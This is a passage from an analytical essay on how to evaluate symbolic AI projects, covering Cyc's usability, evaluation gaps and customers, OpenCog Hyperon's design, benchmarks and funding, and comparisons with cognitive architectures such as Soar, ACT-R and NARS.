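Researchers with a licence for ResearchCyc could examine it for as long as they liked. Davis put its size at 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. A year later, the full system had about five times as many assertions.

In 2010 Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran published a study of ResearchCyc's usability. ResearchCyc's knowledge was divided into thousands of microtheories, arranged in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Every microtheory was linked directly to the most general one, even if it also belonged several levels further down. The clothing microtheory, for instance, was directly below the top one and also below the one for man-made objects. Users therefore had to work out much of the real structure by hand.

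Choosing the right microtheory for a new assertion could take a trained specialist several minutes, a large part of the 8 to 10 minutes the project spent on an average assertion. Staff could save time by entering many assertions in the same place. Davis asked whether the 50 levels were a deliberate feature, an unavoidable result of the design, or carelessness that needed cleaning up.

These difficulties may help explain why so few outsiders used Cyc. Davis listed some successful applications, including question answering, intelligence analysis and improved web search. But most AI researchers who needed everyday knowledge turned to Wikipedia, ConceptNet or the electronic dictionary WordNet. Davis compared them to mathematicians who had Mathematica but tried to extract their algebra from Wikipedia articles.

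### Too little to judge

In a 2015 survey of common-sense reasoning, Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote that an outsider could hardly determine what Cyc had accomplished. The project had published very little in its first 15 years and only somewhat more after that. Several organisations had evaluated Cyc without publishing the results. Davis and Marcus could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialised subjects such as medical records.

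Davis reported in 2016 that AI researchers, including many who worked on knowledge representation, generally regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. He left open whether they were right, and wrote that if they were neglecting a valuable resource, somebody should tell them.

He gave three reasons why Cyc was difficult to evaluate. It had no single task, so outsiders did not know which problems would be a fair test. Its staff had written the assertions by hand, so he presumed nearly all were true, but it was harder to find what was missing because nobody has a complete list of common sense. Cyc was also so hard to use that evaluators would need help from its staff.

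Davis wanted Cyc's staff to publish an overview of the system, a detailed account of at least one subject it handled well, and a large collection of examples. Variations on each example would help explain why Cyc had not followed the wrong rules. An outside team would then test Cyc on several collections of common-sense problems. For each failure, the team would find out whether the knowledge was missing or the inference engine had failed to use it. If the knowledge was missing, the team would estimate how long a staff member and an outside engineer would each need to add it.

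Such an evaluation would have taken four or five experts several months each, about as many part-time consultants, and roughly two months of a staff member's time. If the total came to four person-years, it would have cost $400,000 at Cyc's usual rate, or 0.2 percent of what the project had spent by 2019. Cycorp has not published the results of one.

Davis got another look at Cyc's contents through CycIC, a set of common-sense questions generated from Cyc to test other AI systems. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, Davis (2020) found that a few templates accounted for a large number of questions. One template, used 639 times, asked what time somebody returned a missed call, given the time of the call and a delay of 1 to 12 hours. With 24 possible times and 12 possible delays, this template can produce only 288 different questions, and one of them appeared eight times.

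Another 673 questions were about bets, such as whether any sea is a picnic ham. Davis objected that 13 questions about car inspections were wrong, because several faults they treated as harmless would make a car fail.

Davis thought the questions mostly showed that Cyc had a huge classification of things and a random collection of inference techniques. This is some evidence that classification made up much of the knowledge base, but not a reliable estimate of its share, because facts about categories are especially easy to turn into questions automatically.

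### What the customers bought

Davis was certain only that Cyc's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had kept paying the bills for 30 years. It is harder to establish what satisfied them.

*One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* reported that Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its technical systems. It also cited a document leaked by Edward Snowden, which suggested that the US National Security Agency had used Cyc to look for terrorist threats in international communications. Other known uses included interpreting ambiguous terms for the search engine Lycos and finding weaknesses in computer networks.

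Detailed public descriptions exist for only two Cyc applications, the Cleveland Clinic's patient search and the Terrorism Knowledge Base. In the terrorism system, an analyst typed a question in fairly formal English. Cyc matched it against known words and sentence patterns, used its knowledge to remove implausible interpretations, and displayed pieces of a possible query. The analyst selected the right pieces, and Cyc assembled the query and returned an answer with the reasoning behind it.

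One question was which terrorists could learn to make which biological agents. Answering it takes more than looking up a name, and general knowledge about people's abilities could help. But the analyst still had to choose between interpretations, which was one of the jobs Lenat had expected common sense to do.

Cyc also generated scenarios for possible attacks. *U.S. News & World Report* credited it in 2003 with predicting that somebody might send anthrax through the mail. The same article mentioned another scenario, in which 1,000 dolphins trained by al-Qaeda carried explosives to the Hoover Dam. Judging whether the anthrax prediction was impressive would require the full list of scenarios and the probability Cyc gave each one, because a program that lists enough possible attacks will eventually include one that happens.

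Some of Cyc's paid work may not have needed common sense. Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha, recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat tended to play down common sense when they discussed Cyc and talked about defence, intelligence and health care instead. Wolfram repeatedly had to tell him that Wolfram|Alpha already had systematic data and algorithms in those areas.

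MIT Technology Review reported in 2016 that Lucid, the company selling applications of Cyc, was developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge. This might have been a clearer test, because the public could have seen how well Cyc handled unexpected everyday questions, but there is no known record of a release.

Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people had confused this part of Cyc with the whole and that separate versions had begun to diverge. ResearchCyc closed in about 2019. These closures are weak evidence of failure, because a company may have good commercial reasons to stop giving away part of a product. OpenCyc had attracted few users, but it had some value. Chaudhri and colleagues note that a version of its ontology, extended to cover vision, space and language, is still available.

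### Accounts from former employees

Several people who say they used to work at Cycorp have described it in online discussions. Nobody has verified their accounts, and disappointed employees may be more likely than contented ones to write about a former employer.

One account claims that much of Cyc's output in customer projects came from special-purpose algorithms that programmers had written, sometimes the night before a demonstration. Lenat supposedly believed that Cyc had worked out the answers from general principles, and the programmers did not correct him. Some posts also question whether customers needed Cyc, because a simpler system built for their field might have produced most of the same results. It was unclear whether the remaining benefit justified the extra complexity.

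Alongside their criticisms, the accounts describe an intellectually lively company that had solved difficult problems in large-scale reasoning and sold working products.

The claim about custom programming is plausible, because Lenat and Marcus themselves wrote that staff often built new inference engines for new applications. They and the former employees seem to disagree about how much general reasoning remained. Cycorp could settle this by publishing the code and assertions it wrote for a few projects, with a log showing which of them produced each answer.

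### The case for Cyc

Cycorp has survived much longer than most AI companies. In his tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus complained that hardly anybody gave it credit for this. He compared it with Babylon Health, a medical AI company once worth about $2 billion, which had just gone bankrupt after ten years. According to Lenat, Cycorp had stayed profitable for decades, so its customers presumably got something worth paying for.

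Cycorp's customers were not necessarily paying for common sense. At a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Cycorp's representative said that it was effectively an expert-systems company, and the last large one still in business.

Cyc's explanations alone may have been worth the price. A bank or hospital sometimes has to justify a decision, and an auditor can go through a Cyc argument step by step, find a false assertion and have it corrected. Cycorp was right to advertise this in 2021, when most machine-learning systems offered nothing comparable. But a narrow expert system can provide the same kind of explanation, so this advantage isn't evidence that Cyc was approaching general intelligence.

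Cycorp also had good reasons to keep some results private. A bank would not want traders to know how it detects insider trading, and an intelligence agency rarely publicizes its successes. But Cycorp still published some research, and its publication list for 2014 to 2017 includes papers on faster reasoning in large knowledge bases and on a program that read about molecular biology and formed hypotheses.

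Marcus considered Cyc a pioneering experiment that "never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure. He quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who said that Cyc had been the first project to show that explicit symbols could capture significant portions of common sense, and that it remained the most advanced in the range of thoughts it could express. Forbus's opinion deserves particular weight because his research group had used Cyc's representations for decades.

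Marcus thought Cyc's biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary. He and Lenat tried to make up for this with a long paper on what had worked, what had failed and what Lenat would have done differently. They had drafted nearly 40,000 words when Lenat fell ill, and they never finished it. In their shorter 2023 paper, they recommended combining Cyc's approach with language models.

Wolfram called Cyc a magnificent experiment and admired Lenat's persistence and honesty. Shortly before Wolfram|Alpha launched in 2009, Lenat told him that Cycorp had been trying to do something similar for years and that Wolfram had now succeeded.

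Wolfram never managed to use Cyc. Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually admitted he was worried Wolfram would think it was "bogus". Wolfram replied that he wanted to find what was good in Cyc, not criticize its flaws.

Wolfram had a useful test in mind for Cyc. Wolfram|Alpha could solve equations but not a word problem about a girl who has 7 marbles and loses 3 down a drain, because it lacked the common-sense knowledge that losing marbles leaves her with fewer. If Cyc could turn such problems into equations, Wolfram|Alpha could then solve them. Cyc's team never tried it, despite many reminders from Wolfram.

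### Working from the archives

In the April 2025 essay, Liu tried to get around the lack of access by collecting everything about Cyc that had become public, including recorded talks, news reports, forum posts and archived copies of websites. From these sources, Liu found that Cycorp had removed most of its technical documentation from the internet between 2014 and 2016, around the time it turned to commercial work. Liu saved much of this material and made it available to others.

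Liu also emailed Cycorp to ask about the current size of the knowledge base, the cost of new entries, the company's leaders, its plans for open-source releases, its results on standard tests, and whether any hospitals still used Cyc. Cycorp did not reply.

Liu found no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also argued that all known commercial uses relied on standard methods, and that companies such as Oracle and IBM offered much the same services.

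Old documents are good evidence of what Lenat predicted and when, but not of what Cycorp's private systems could do. The known applications may be unrepresentative, especially if the most valuable ones were also the most secret. Liu therefore had better grounds for saying that nobody had demonstrated general intelligence than for suggesting that Cyc gave its customers nothing special.

Liu's most convincing argument concerns Cyc's ability to read English. Liu found only four published examples of Cyc translating an English sentence into CycL, all of them simple. In the terrorism and Cleveland Clinic systems, users had to choose from interpretations that Cyc suggested. Pupils playing an arithmetic game from Cycorp picked from prepared answers instead of typing their own. (In 2015 Lenat showed Wolfram a mathematics game, probably the same one, and told him it did not use Cyc.) Asking questions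 in their own words would have saved analysts and doctors time, so Cycorp had a good commercial reason to offer this if Cyc could do it.

### Cycorp since Lenat's death

In 2025, more than 50 researchers who wanted to build a new shared knowledge resource discussed the idea at a workshop. In their write-up of the workshop, Chaudhri and colleagues credited Cyc with creating the first large-scale database of common-sense knowledge and attempting to represent complex knowledge across the whole human world. Commercial knowledge bases such as Google's had mostly avoided common sense and recorded relationships between people, places and organisations.

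They also wrote that restricted access had made it hard for an open community to form around Cyc, and that OpenCyc contained too little of the full system to be widely useful. Their proposed resource would consist of modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library. They suggested evaluating its general knowledge by checking it for consistency and completeness, and by measuring whether it improved performance on a set of tasks. They also suggested counting how many people other than its creators reused the resource, a measure on which Cyc would have done poorly.

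In 1995, Lenat asked whether users would do just as well with something simpler than Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues thought this question was still open 30 years later. But other methods had by then made great progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, such as translation and searching for information.

Little is certain about Cycorp in 2026. Its website was still advertising Cyc in spring 2025, and Chaudhri and colleagues wrote that September that the project was continuing. Neither fact shows how many people work there, who directs the research, or whether the company still aims for general intelligence. The latest published figure for the size of the knowledge base is for 2022.

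### What silence can show

How much Cycorp's silence reveals depends on how likely the company would have been to publicise a success. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Cyc can learn by reading ordinary books. Cycorp could have demonstrated this without exposing any customer's secrets, so the outsider might put the chance of silence at only 20 percent if Cyc had the ability, and at 100 percent if it did not. After years without a demonstration, the probability that Cyc can do it becomes:

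```
(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%
```

Now suppose we ask whether common sense improved Cyc's work for an intelligence agency. Even if it did, there might be a 90 percent chance that no one would report it publicly. The same calculation then gives a 47 percent probability that it did, barely lower than before. The exact numbers are invented, but they illustrate why secrecy explains the lack of public evidence much better for some claims about Cyc than for others.

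Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that Cyc did not learn mainly by reading and did not become generally intelligent. They can't tell how complete its common-sense knowledge was, or whether that knowledge helped particular customers.

Cycorp could clear up part of this without revealing how its software works. Independent experts could sign a confidentiality agreement and sort 1,000 randomly chosen assertions into common-sense rules, classification and specialist knowledge. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate each category's share to within about three percentage points.

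## OpenCog and the problem of measuring an unfinished design

Anyone can download OpenCog's code, so outsiders depend less on its builders for access than they did with Cyc. But OpenCog is harder to judge in another way, because its builders expect its parts to become powerful only in combination and haven't finished combining them. A weak result could mean that the design is wrong, or just that it is incomplete.

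### From Webmind to Hyperon

In the early 1990s, Ben Goertzel wrote programs that were supposed to organise themselves by recognising patterns, but they led to nothing practical. He recalled in a 2023 talk that he had wondered whether the programs were too small or whether something was wrong with the whole approach.

In his next project, Webmind, he tried to solve the problem of size by running pattern-recognising programs across the internet, but the technology of the late 1990s was inadequate. Webmind's successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, used similar ideas but organised them around a single shared memory, the Atomspace. This suited ordinary computers better because they separate memory from processing. Novamente produced research papers and a few practical applications, mostly in language processing and signal analysis.

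In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released large parts of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. It proved hard to use and scale up. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to a library for neural networks, but OpenCog ran far more slowly than the networks. Around 2020 several developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch. The new version is OpenCog Hyperon, and the old one is now called OpenCog Classic.

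In 2023 the team planned to release an early test version of Hyperon by the end of March 2024. SecurityBrief Asia later reported a release that improved Atomspace and Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa. Hyperon is a rewrite of OpenCog Classic, which makes OpenCog's record harder to interpret, since an old demonstration of Classic is only weak evidence of what Hyperon can do.

### One memory for facts and programs

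Everything in the Atomspace is an atom, which is either a node, such as "Paris", or a link between other atoms. An ordinary graph can store the triple "Paris, capital of, France". In the Atomspace, a link can also point to another link, which makes it easy to record that Anna doubts Paris is the capital of France. Potapov said the team had considered existing graph databases, but these would have needed extra nodes for such nested statements.

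MeTTa programs work by matching patterns against the Atomspace. Here is a small one:

```
(Ana sings in the choir)
(Tom plays football)
! (match &self ($x sings in the choir) (invite $x to rehearsal))
```

The first two lines go into the Atomspace. The exclamation mark makes the interpreter run the third line immediately. It searches for any statement that fits the pattern `$x sings in the choir`, finds Ana, and returns `(invite Ana to rehearsal)`. Stored statements can contain variables too, so one search can find both particular facts and general rules.

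The Atomspace also stores the program, so other programs can inspect and rewrite it. This is the main reason the team designed a new language. If they had written the reasoning rules in Python, Hyperon could not have reasoned about those rules the way it reasons about facts.

### A deduction with probabilities

OpenCog reasons mainly with probabilistic logic networks. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2008) describes them as a way to bring uncertain kinds of reasoning, such as analogy and speculation, within logic. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1. The strength of the link from A to B, written s(AB), is the proportion of As that are also Bs, and s(B) is the proportion of Bs in the whole population.

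Suppose 80 percent of a town's choir can read music, and 90 percent of the townspeople who can read music own an instrument. In the whole town, 20 percent of people can read music and 30 percent own an instrument. The system has to estimate what percentage of the choir owns an instrument.

```
A = sings in the choir   B = reads music   C = owns an instrument
s(AB) = 0.8    s(BC) = 0.9    s(B) = 0.2    s(C) = 0.3

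s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))
      = 0.8 × 0.9     + 0.2         × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9)     / (1 − 0.2)
      = 0.72          + 0.2         × 0.15
      = 0.75
```

The first term covers choir members who read music, and the second covers those who don't. People who read music and own an instrument make up 18 percent of the town, which leaves 12 percent who own one but don't read music, or 15 percent of the non-readers.

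This formula follows from the rules of probability if we assume that choir members are as likely to own an instrument as other people who read music, or as other people who don't, depending on which group they belong to. This assumption could easily be false, because some people may sing because they have no instrument. If the choir makes up less than 2.5 percent of the town, the four starting numbers are consistent with any answer from 0 to 100 percent. So 0.75 is a reasonable guess but hasn't been proven.

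OpenCog also attaches a confidence to each conclusion, which helps distinguish a well-supported number from a guess. Cyc's staff had to invent such numbers and eventually gave them up. OpenCog can calculate them where it has data to count, but it still needs good estimates for everyday knowledge that nobody has counted.

### How the parts are supposed to help each other

MOSES, another part of OpenCog, evolves short programs. It produces variations on a program, scores them on a task, and builds new variations from the best ones. For example, it might use a set of medical records to find a short rule that predicts a diagnosis from three symptoms.

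The attention system allocates processing time among atoms. Atoms that have been useful receive more of an artificial currency, and the other parts of the system then process them more. This could greatly reduce the number of paths to search. A chain of five reasoning steps with 1,000 options at each step has a quadrillion possible paths. If the attention system narrows each step to 20 promising options, only 3.2 million paths remain.

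This is a simple case of cognitive synergy. Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) connects synergy to different kinds of memory, including memory for facts, procedures and experiences. Each kind has its own method of creating knowledge, and each method needs help from the others when it has too many possibilities to search. Goertzel formalized this idea mathematically partly because he hoped to evaluate how much synergy a given design has.

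### Why a partial system might do badly

Researchers agree fairly well on what would count as a finished artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as a system that could pass a university course under the same conditions as a human student. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and Wigmore asked why there was no similar agreement about a system that was halfway there.

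Proposed tests included making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, and learning to play an arbitrary video game. Some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass such a test, while others expected a narrow program to pass with a few tricks.

Goertzel and Wigmore offered an explanation based on synergy. They suggested that if human-level intelligence needs ten components, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly work at all. They also supposed that for any particular task, somebody could write a much simpler program that would beat a system with only six components. This seemed plausible to them because, as they had found with OpenCog, a component that has to cooperate with nine others takes more work to build than one that works alone.

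If they were right, a half-built AGI would score lower than narrow programs on every test, even if its design was perfect. They concluded that developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two thirds of an AGI might be as useless as two thirds of a brain.

Some machines do behave like this. An aeroplane can't fly at all without wings, but engineers can test the engine on a stand and the wings in a wind tunnel, so they have good evidence about the design long before the first flight.

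The comparison with the brain is weaker. Some children who have had half of the brain removed to stop severe seizures go on to walk, talk and attend school, though the remaining half has many of the same kinds of parts, so this is not quite like removing four components out of ten. Evolution is a better counterexample, because it produced the human brain through a long series of simpler brains, nearly all of them useful to the animals that had them.

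### Whether any result could count against the design

The obvious objection is that this argument protects OpenCog from negative evidence. A sound design and a hopeless one would both do badly when half finished, so a bad result would hardly change anyone's opinion of OpenCog. For the same reason, the argument explains why good results might be missing but gives a funder no grounds for optimism.

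It also matters who decides when the system is complete. Goertzel and Wigmore didn't claim that AGI needs exactly ten components, and they suspected many routes could lead to it. If a system with all its planned components failed, its builders could always say it needed another one. Cyc had a similar problem when its target size kept changing.

Goertzel and Wigmore wrote that they were not trying to avoid tests and would celebrate if somebody found a good one. Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, later proposed scoring a system on a standard set of queries covering the main aspects of human-like intelligence, whatever methods it used to answer them. But in a survey the same year, Goertzel (2014) still considered measures of partial progress controversial and problematic.

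In the comments on the 2011 post, a reader suggested measuring progress by applying a system to narrow problems that its developers had not programmed it to solve. Goertzel replied that developers who accept a particular theory can measure progress in terms of that theory. He thought it was hard to find a measure that depends only on what a system accomplishes, so that sceptics would accept it too.

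Another reader suggested text compression, which means storing a text in as little space as possible. Goertzel thought that minor tweaks to existing programs could win modest improvements without leading towards AGI. This was a fair criticism of a compression contest. But a program that predicts text well can also compress it well, so the measure was closely related to the training goal that gave language models a surprisingly wide range of abilities.

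He was more hopeful about tests that give a system many different tasks without announcing them in advance. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on such a test until they were complete enough for synergy to take effect. Their scores would then jump and keep rising steadily.

ARC-AGI-3 now comes close to part of this test. A program has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out their rules and goals without written instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a score of 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The paper comes from the AGI Society, which runs the conference series where Goertzel presents Hyperon.

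The environments cover a much narrower range than Goertzel had in mind, but GPT-6 Astra's scores are evidence against the view that a system needs OpenCog's kind of architecture to handle unfamiliar problems. They also weaken the argument that partial progress can't be usefully tested. The Hyperon team could test a language model in the environments with and without Hyperon's additions and compare the scores.

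### The 2012 roadmap

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) tried to describe the path to AGI as a series of stages. Their roadmap grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, and Goertzel was one of the twelve authors. They thought the greatest obstacle to progress, apart from the technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

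Their goal came from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, who argued that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid work. He wanted a single system that people could teach to do thousands of different jobs. Adams and colleagues contrasted such a system with IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but which engineers would have had to largely reprogram before it could work in insurance.

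The roadmap adopted eight characteristics of suitable tasks and environments and twelve requirements for the systems themselves. Two of the requirements were that a system must handle new tasks without reprogramming and keep learning as it works. The environment had to be open, so that the system could not rely on a fixed list of objects and events.

The paper based the stages on human development from birth to adulthood. One axis of its map followed the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how an individual child's thinking develops. The other followed Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and their culture. The paper placed seven test scenarios on the map as milestones but did not prescribe a route between them.

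This was a sensible way to get researchers with different designs to agree on something. But a machine doesn't have to develop in the same order as a child. Language models could write essays before robots could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A system can therefore reach an advanced milestone while failing an early one, so its position on the map can't simply be read as a percentage of progress.

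Adams and colleagues also repeated a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design meeting some of the requirements may prove impossible to extend to the rest. Partial results can therefore make a design look better than it is, as well as worse. The roadmap left that problem to individual research teams.

### The tests proposed in 2026

Goertzel's position had changed considerably by the summer of 2026. His *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposed adding one mechanism to Hyperon at a time, testing the new version against the old one, and then keeping the mechanism, setting it aside or rejecting it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and ASI for artificial superintelligence.) He still thought 20 mechanisms might produce a jump in performance that 19 would not. But he now expected a good mechanism to improve many measurements as soon as the team added it, even if it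 made a few others slightly worse.

The newer position is compatible with part of the 2011 argument, since a half-built system might lose to a specialised program at every stage and still improve on its own previous version. But it does not fit the idea that a system with six or seven of its ten components can hardly do anything. The newer position is also much easier to test, because a long series of additions with no measurable benefit would count against it.

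One part of the proposal would measure synergy directly by testing a system with neither of two mechanisms, with each one alone, and with both. For example, the original system might solve 40 percent of a set of problems, rising to 45 percent with better reasoning alone and 43 percent with better attention control alone.

```
Expected with both, if the gains just add up:  40 + 5 + 3 = 48%
Measured with both:                                         60%
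Synergy:                                                    12 points
```

These numbers are invented, but the method would work even if most of the planned mechanisms were still missing. Chance could easily produce a 12-point difference with separate sets of 100 problems for each version, but almost certainly not with sets of 1,000.

If the team wants to test every combination of mechanisms, each added mechanism doubles the number of versions to test. Three mechanisms need eight versions, ten need 1,024, and 20 need more than a million. For a large system, it would be more practical to remove one mechanism at a time and check how much performance drops.

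Goertzel's proposed test suite has ten parts, including a maze, a robot garden, a software workshop, a virtual science laboratory and a simulated society. He wants it to produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a single score. He also wants to measure learning speed, cost, and how often people have to step in to help the system. He would not accept one impressive demonstration or a win on one narrow benchmark as progress.

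The suite includes good ways to check the tests themselves. Developers would build narrow programs for each task, freeze them, and try them on newly generated problems. If a random or very simple program did well, the task would be too easy. To find out why an agent got lost in the maze, testers could give it a perfect map. If the agent then found its way, its own map had been the problem. If it was still lost, its planning was probably at fault.

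But the team had not built any of this when Goertzel and his colleagues discussed it the day after a conference in July 2026. Goertzel admitted that they did not yet have the set of tests their method required, so they had no baseline for measuring progress. He also expected Hyperon's own agents to build most of the environments. That would save a lot of work, but an outside group should write and keep the final set of hidden problems, because developers can favour their own system without meaning to.

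### What people have built with OpenCog

OpenCog's own list of past projects includes robotics, finance, genomics, predicting risk from doctors' notes, and a virtual dog that played fetch. Most of these applications needed only some of OpenCog's methods, so they are better evidence that the individual methods were useful than that the methods worked well together.

Suppose MOSES found a good rule for predicting a disease from genetic data. Researchers would naturally compare MOSES with other programs that learn such rules. A clear win would be evidence for MOSES, but it would be evidence for cognitive synergy only if the result got worse when they switched off the other parts of OpenCog.

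The same problem affects robot dialogue. In 2023 Goertzel and his co-authors described the software behind Grace, a humanoid robot for elder care. It combined language models, other specially trained neural networks, and OpenCog Classic, which handled some aspects of meaning and memory. The team was working to replace OpenCog Classic with Hyperon. Observers can't tell from a good conversation with Grace how much OpenCog contributed, because language models can hold a conversation without it.

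Rejuve Biotech, a related company, studied fruit flies that live five to eight times longer than normal. Hyperon helped organise data about fly genes, and the team was experimenting with probabilistic logic to work out which findings might apply to people. This is a promising use for explicit reasoning because there was too little data for the usual machine-learning methods. The method would count as a success only if it identified something that experiments then confirmed.

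Unlike the virtual dog, which existed, other projects in the 2023 overview were still ideas, such as an assistant that plays Minecraft and a population of virtual creatures in an online world.

OmegaClaw is a recent agent that joins a language model to a memory and reasoning system in the Atomspace. Goertzel described it in a 2026 interview, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The basic agent is only about 200 lines of MeTTa. When a user suggests a change to its memory or reasoning, OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code during the conversation.

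Sometimes it broke itself this way or badly misunderstood what the user wanted, so the developers had it try changes on a copy first. At the time of the interview, it also lacked the sophisticated goal system that the team planned to add by the end of the summer.

Goertzel said that OmegaClaw was not yet an AGI, but that it had better memory, reasoning and personality than similar agents without a symbolic memory. A blind comparison of OmegaClaw with and without the Atomspace could test this easily. The language model would have to stay the same, because replacing it with a newer one might improve the results more than anything in Hyperon.

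### Speed

The clearest measurements of Hyperon concern its programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had once believed that serious AGI researchers should avoid inventing languages, because some found after 30 years that they had spent most of their careers on programming tools. He thought MeTTa was different because the team had already built several prototypes and had a good idea of what they needed.

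Early MeTTa was very slow. In *Mettamorph speedup*, patham9 (2023) timed a MeTTa program that multiplied the whole numbers from 1 to 30 on an ordinary computer. It took 3.9 seconds on average. The same program took 0.017 seconds, about 228 times faster, after it was automatically translated into another language, Scheme.

A newer tool, PeTTa, translates MeTTa into the logic language Prolog. *MeTTa language transpiler*, by PeTTa's designer, Hammer, reported that it was on average at least about 500 times faster than Hyperon's standard interpreter, and promised reproducible benchmarks. Hammer added that the standard interpreter lacked most of the usual optimisations, so its unusual slowness accounts for much of the gain.

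The speedup is still useful. At 0.13 seconds per step, a million steps of reasoning would take about 36 hours. A program 500 times faster would finish in under five minutes, which would let the team run experiments that had been impractical. But a faster system is not necessarily more intelligent, and the figure does not show how Hyperon compares with any rival.

The developers have bigger goals for MORK, a new storage and processing engine. *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon* sets a goal of making some important uses thousands to millions of times faster. The developers also want MORK to handle more than a billion atoms on a powerful workstation. The table separates goals like these from results.

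| Work | Report | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MeTTa translated into Scheme, 2023 | 228 times faster on one small calculation | published timings |
| PeTTa, 2026 | at least about 500 times faster on average | developer's summary of tests |
| Grace's dialogue system, 2023 | OpenCog Classic handled some meaning and memory | working system |
| OmegaClaw, 2026 | better memory and reasoning than similar agents | developer's impression |
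| MORK | thousands to millions of times faster for some uses | goal |
| Test suite, 2026 | ten environments for measuring progress | design |

News reports can blur these distinctions. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) covered Goertzel's paper setting out PRIMUS, the plan for how Hyperon's parts should work together. Publishing a detailed design is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the design works.

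### People and money

OpenCog has been a small project for most of its history. Goertzel said in 2023 that it had "pretty much failed" to build the large community its name was meant to suggest, although it had attracted a few brilliant volunteers. He said this was because OpenCog Classic was hard to use and lacked attractive demonstrations for newcomers, and because AGI was unpopular. A small group connected with two of his companies, SingularityNET and TrueAGI, had done most of the work on Hyperon, and the 2023 overview acknowledged that this group had been rather insular.

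One copy of the code for MORK (MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel) had 432 commits, or saved sets of changes, which suggests sustained recent work on this one component. But the number of commits is as poor a measure of progress as the number of assertions in Cyc, because a commit can be anything from a spelling correction to a replacement of the whole search method.

In its early years OpenCog received support from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from a Google programme that pays students to work on open-source software. Later supporters included the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the robot maker Hanson Robotics and the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation.

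OpenCog gained a much larger source of money in December 2017, when SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling a new cryptocurrency token that buyers could use to pay for AI services on its network. At Cyc's usual rate of $100,000 per person-year, $36 million would pay for 360 person-years, a little under a fifth of the labour that Lenat reported for Cyc by 2019. But SingularityNET also had to build its network and pay for other projects, so OpenCog's share must have been smaller.

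In 2024 SingularityNET and two other companies, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, combined their tokens. The market value of such tokens can greatly overstate the money available for research, because most of them belong to investors, and a company that holds a lot of its own tokens can't sell them all at once without pushing down the price. To compare OpenCog's funding fairly with Cyc's, one would need to know how much SingularityNET spent each year on salaries and computers for OpenCog.

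## Surveys that compare many projects

Cyc and OpenCog have no test scores in common, and their budgets are hard to compare. Researchers comparing many such projects have therefore checked designs against lists of human abilities, counted projects and staff, and asked whether the changes a team makes to its theory lead to new discoveries.

### Three projects with different aims

Soar and ACT-R appear in most surveys of cognitive architectures. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom published the standard account of Soar in 1987, and its developers have worked on it for nearly four decades, according to *Cognitive Architectures*, an online overview. Soar treats every task as a search. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the state is the current arrangement of the tiles, and each possible slide is an operator. Soar picks an operator, applies it, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

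ACT-R, led by the psychologist John Anderson, is a theory of the human mind written as a computer program. It stores facts separately from if-then rules and recalls facts faster if it has used them often and recently.

Pei Wang of Temple University leads NARS, which has to reason with too little knowledge and time. Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) that NARS attaches a truth value to each statement and adjusts its answers as it re-examines the evidence.

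Progress means something different for each project. ACT-R can't press a button less than a tenth of a second after a signal appears or remember a long list of digits presented at one per second. Its developers consider these limits successes because people have them too. Cyc's staff would have treated "gived" as an error to fix, but in ACT-R such a mistake can support the theory because children make it too. Children learning English often say "gave", then "gived" for a while, then "gave" again, and an ACT-R program that learned the past tense went through the same stages.

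Soar's theory defines intelligence as using all the knowledge one has to reach one's goals. *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures* therefore counts a mistake as a failure of intelligence if the system didn't use knowledge it had, but not if the knowledge was missing. By this definition, Cyc did not become more intelligent just by growing from 1 million to 30 million assertions. Lenat, however, believed missing knowledge was the main thing limiting machines.

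A fair test of NARS would limit time and information. Evaluators could ask for an answer after one second and again after a minute, and see how much the extra time helped. A program that needed an hour, or could not answer whenever one fact was missing, would do badly even if it did well in a chemistry exam.

### The Newell test

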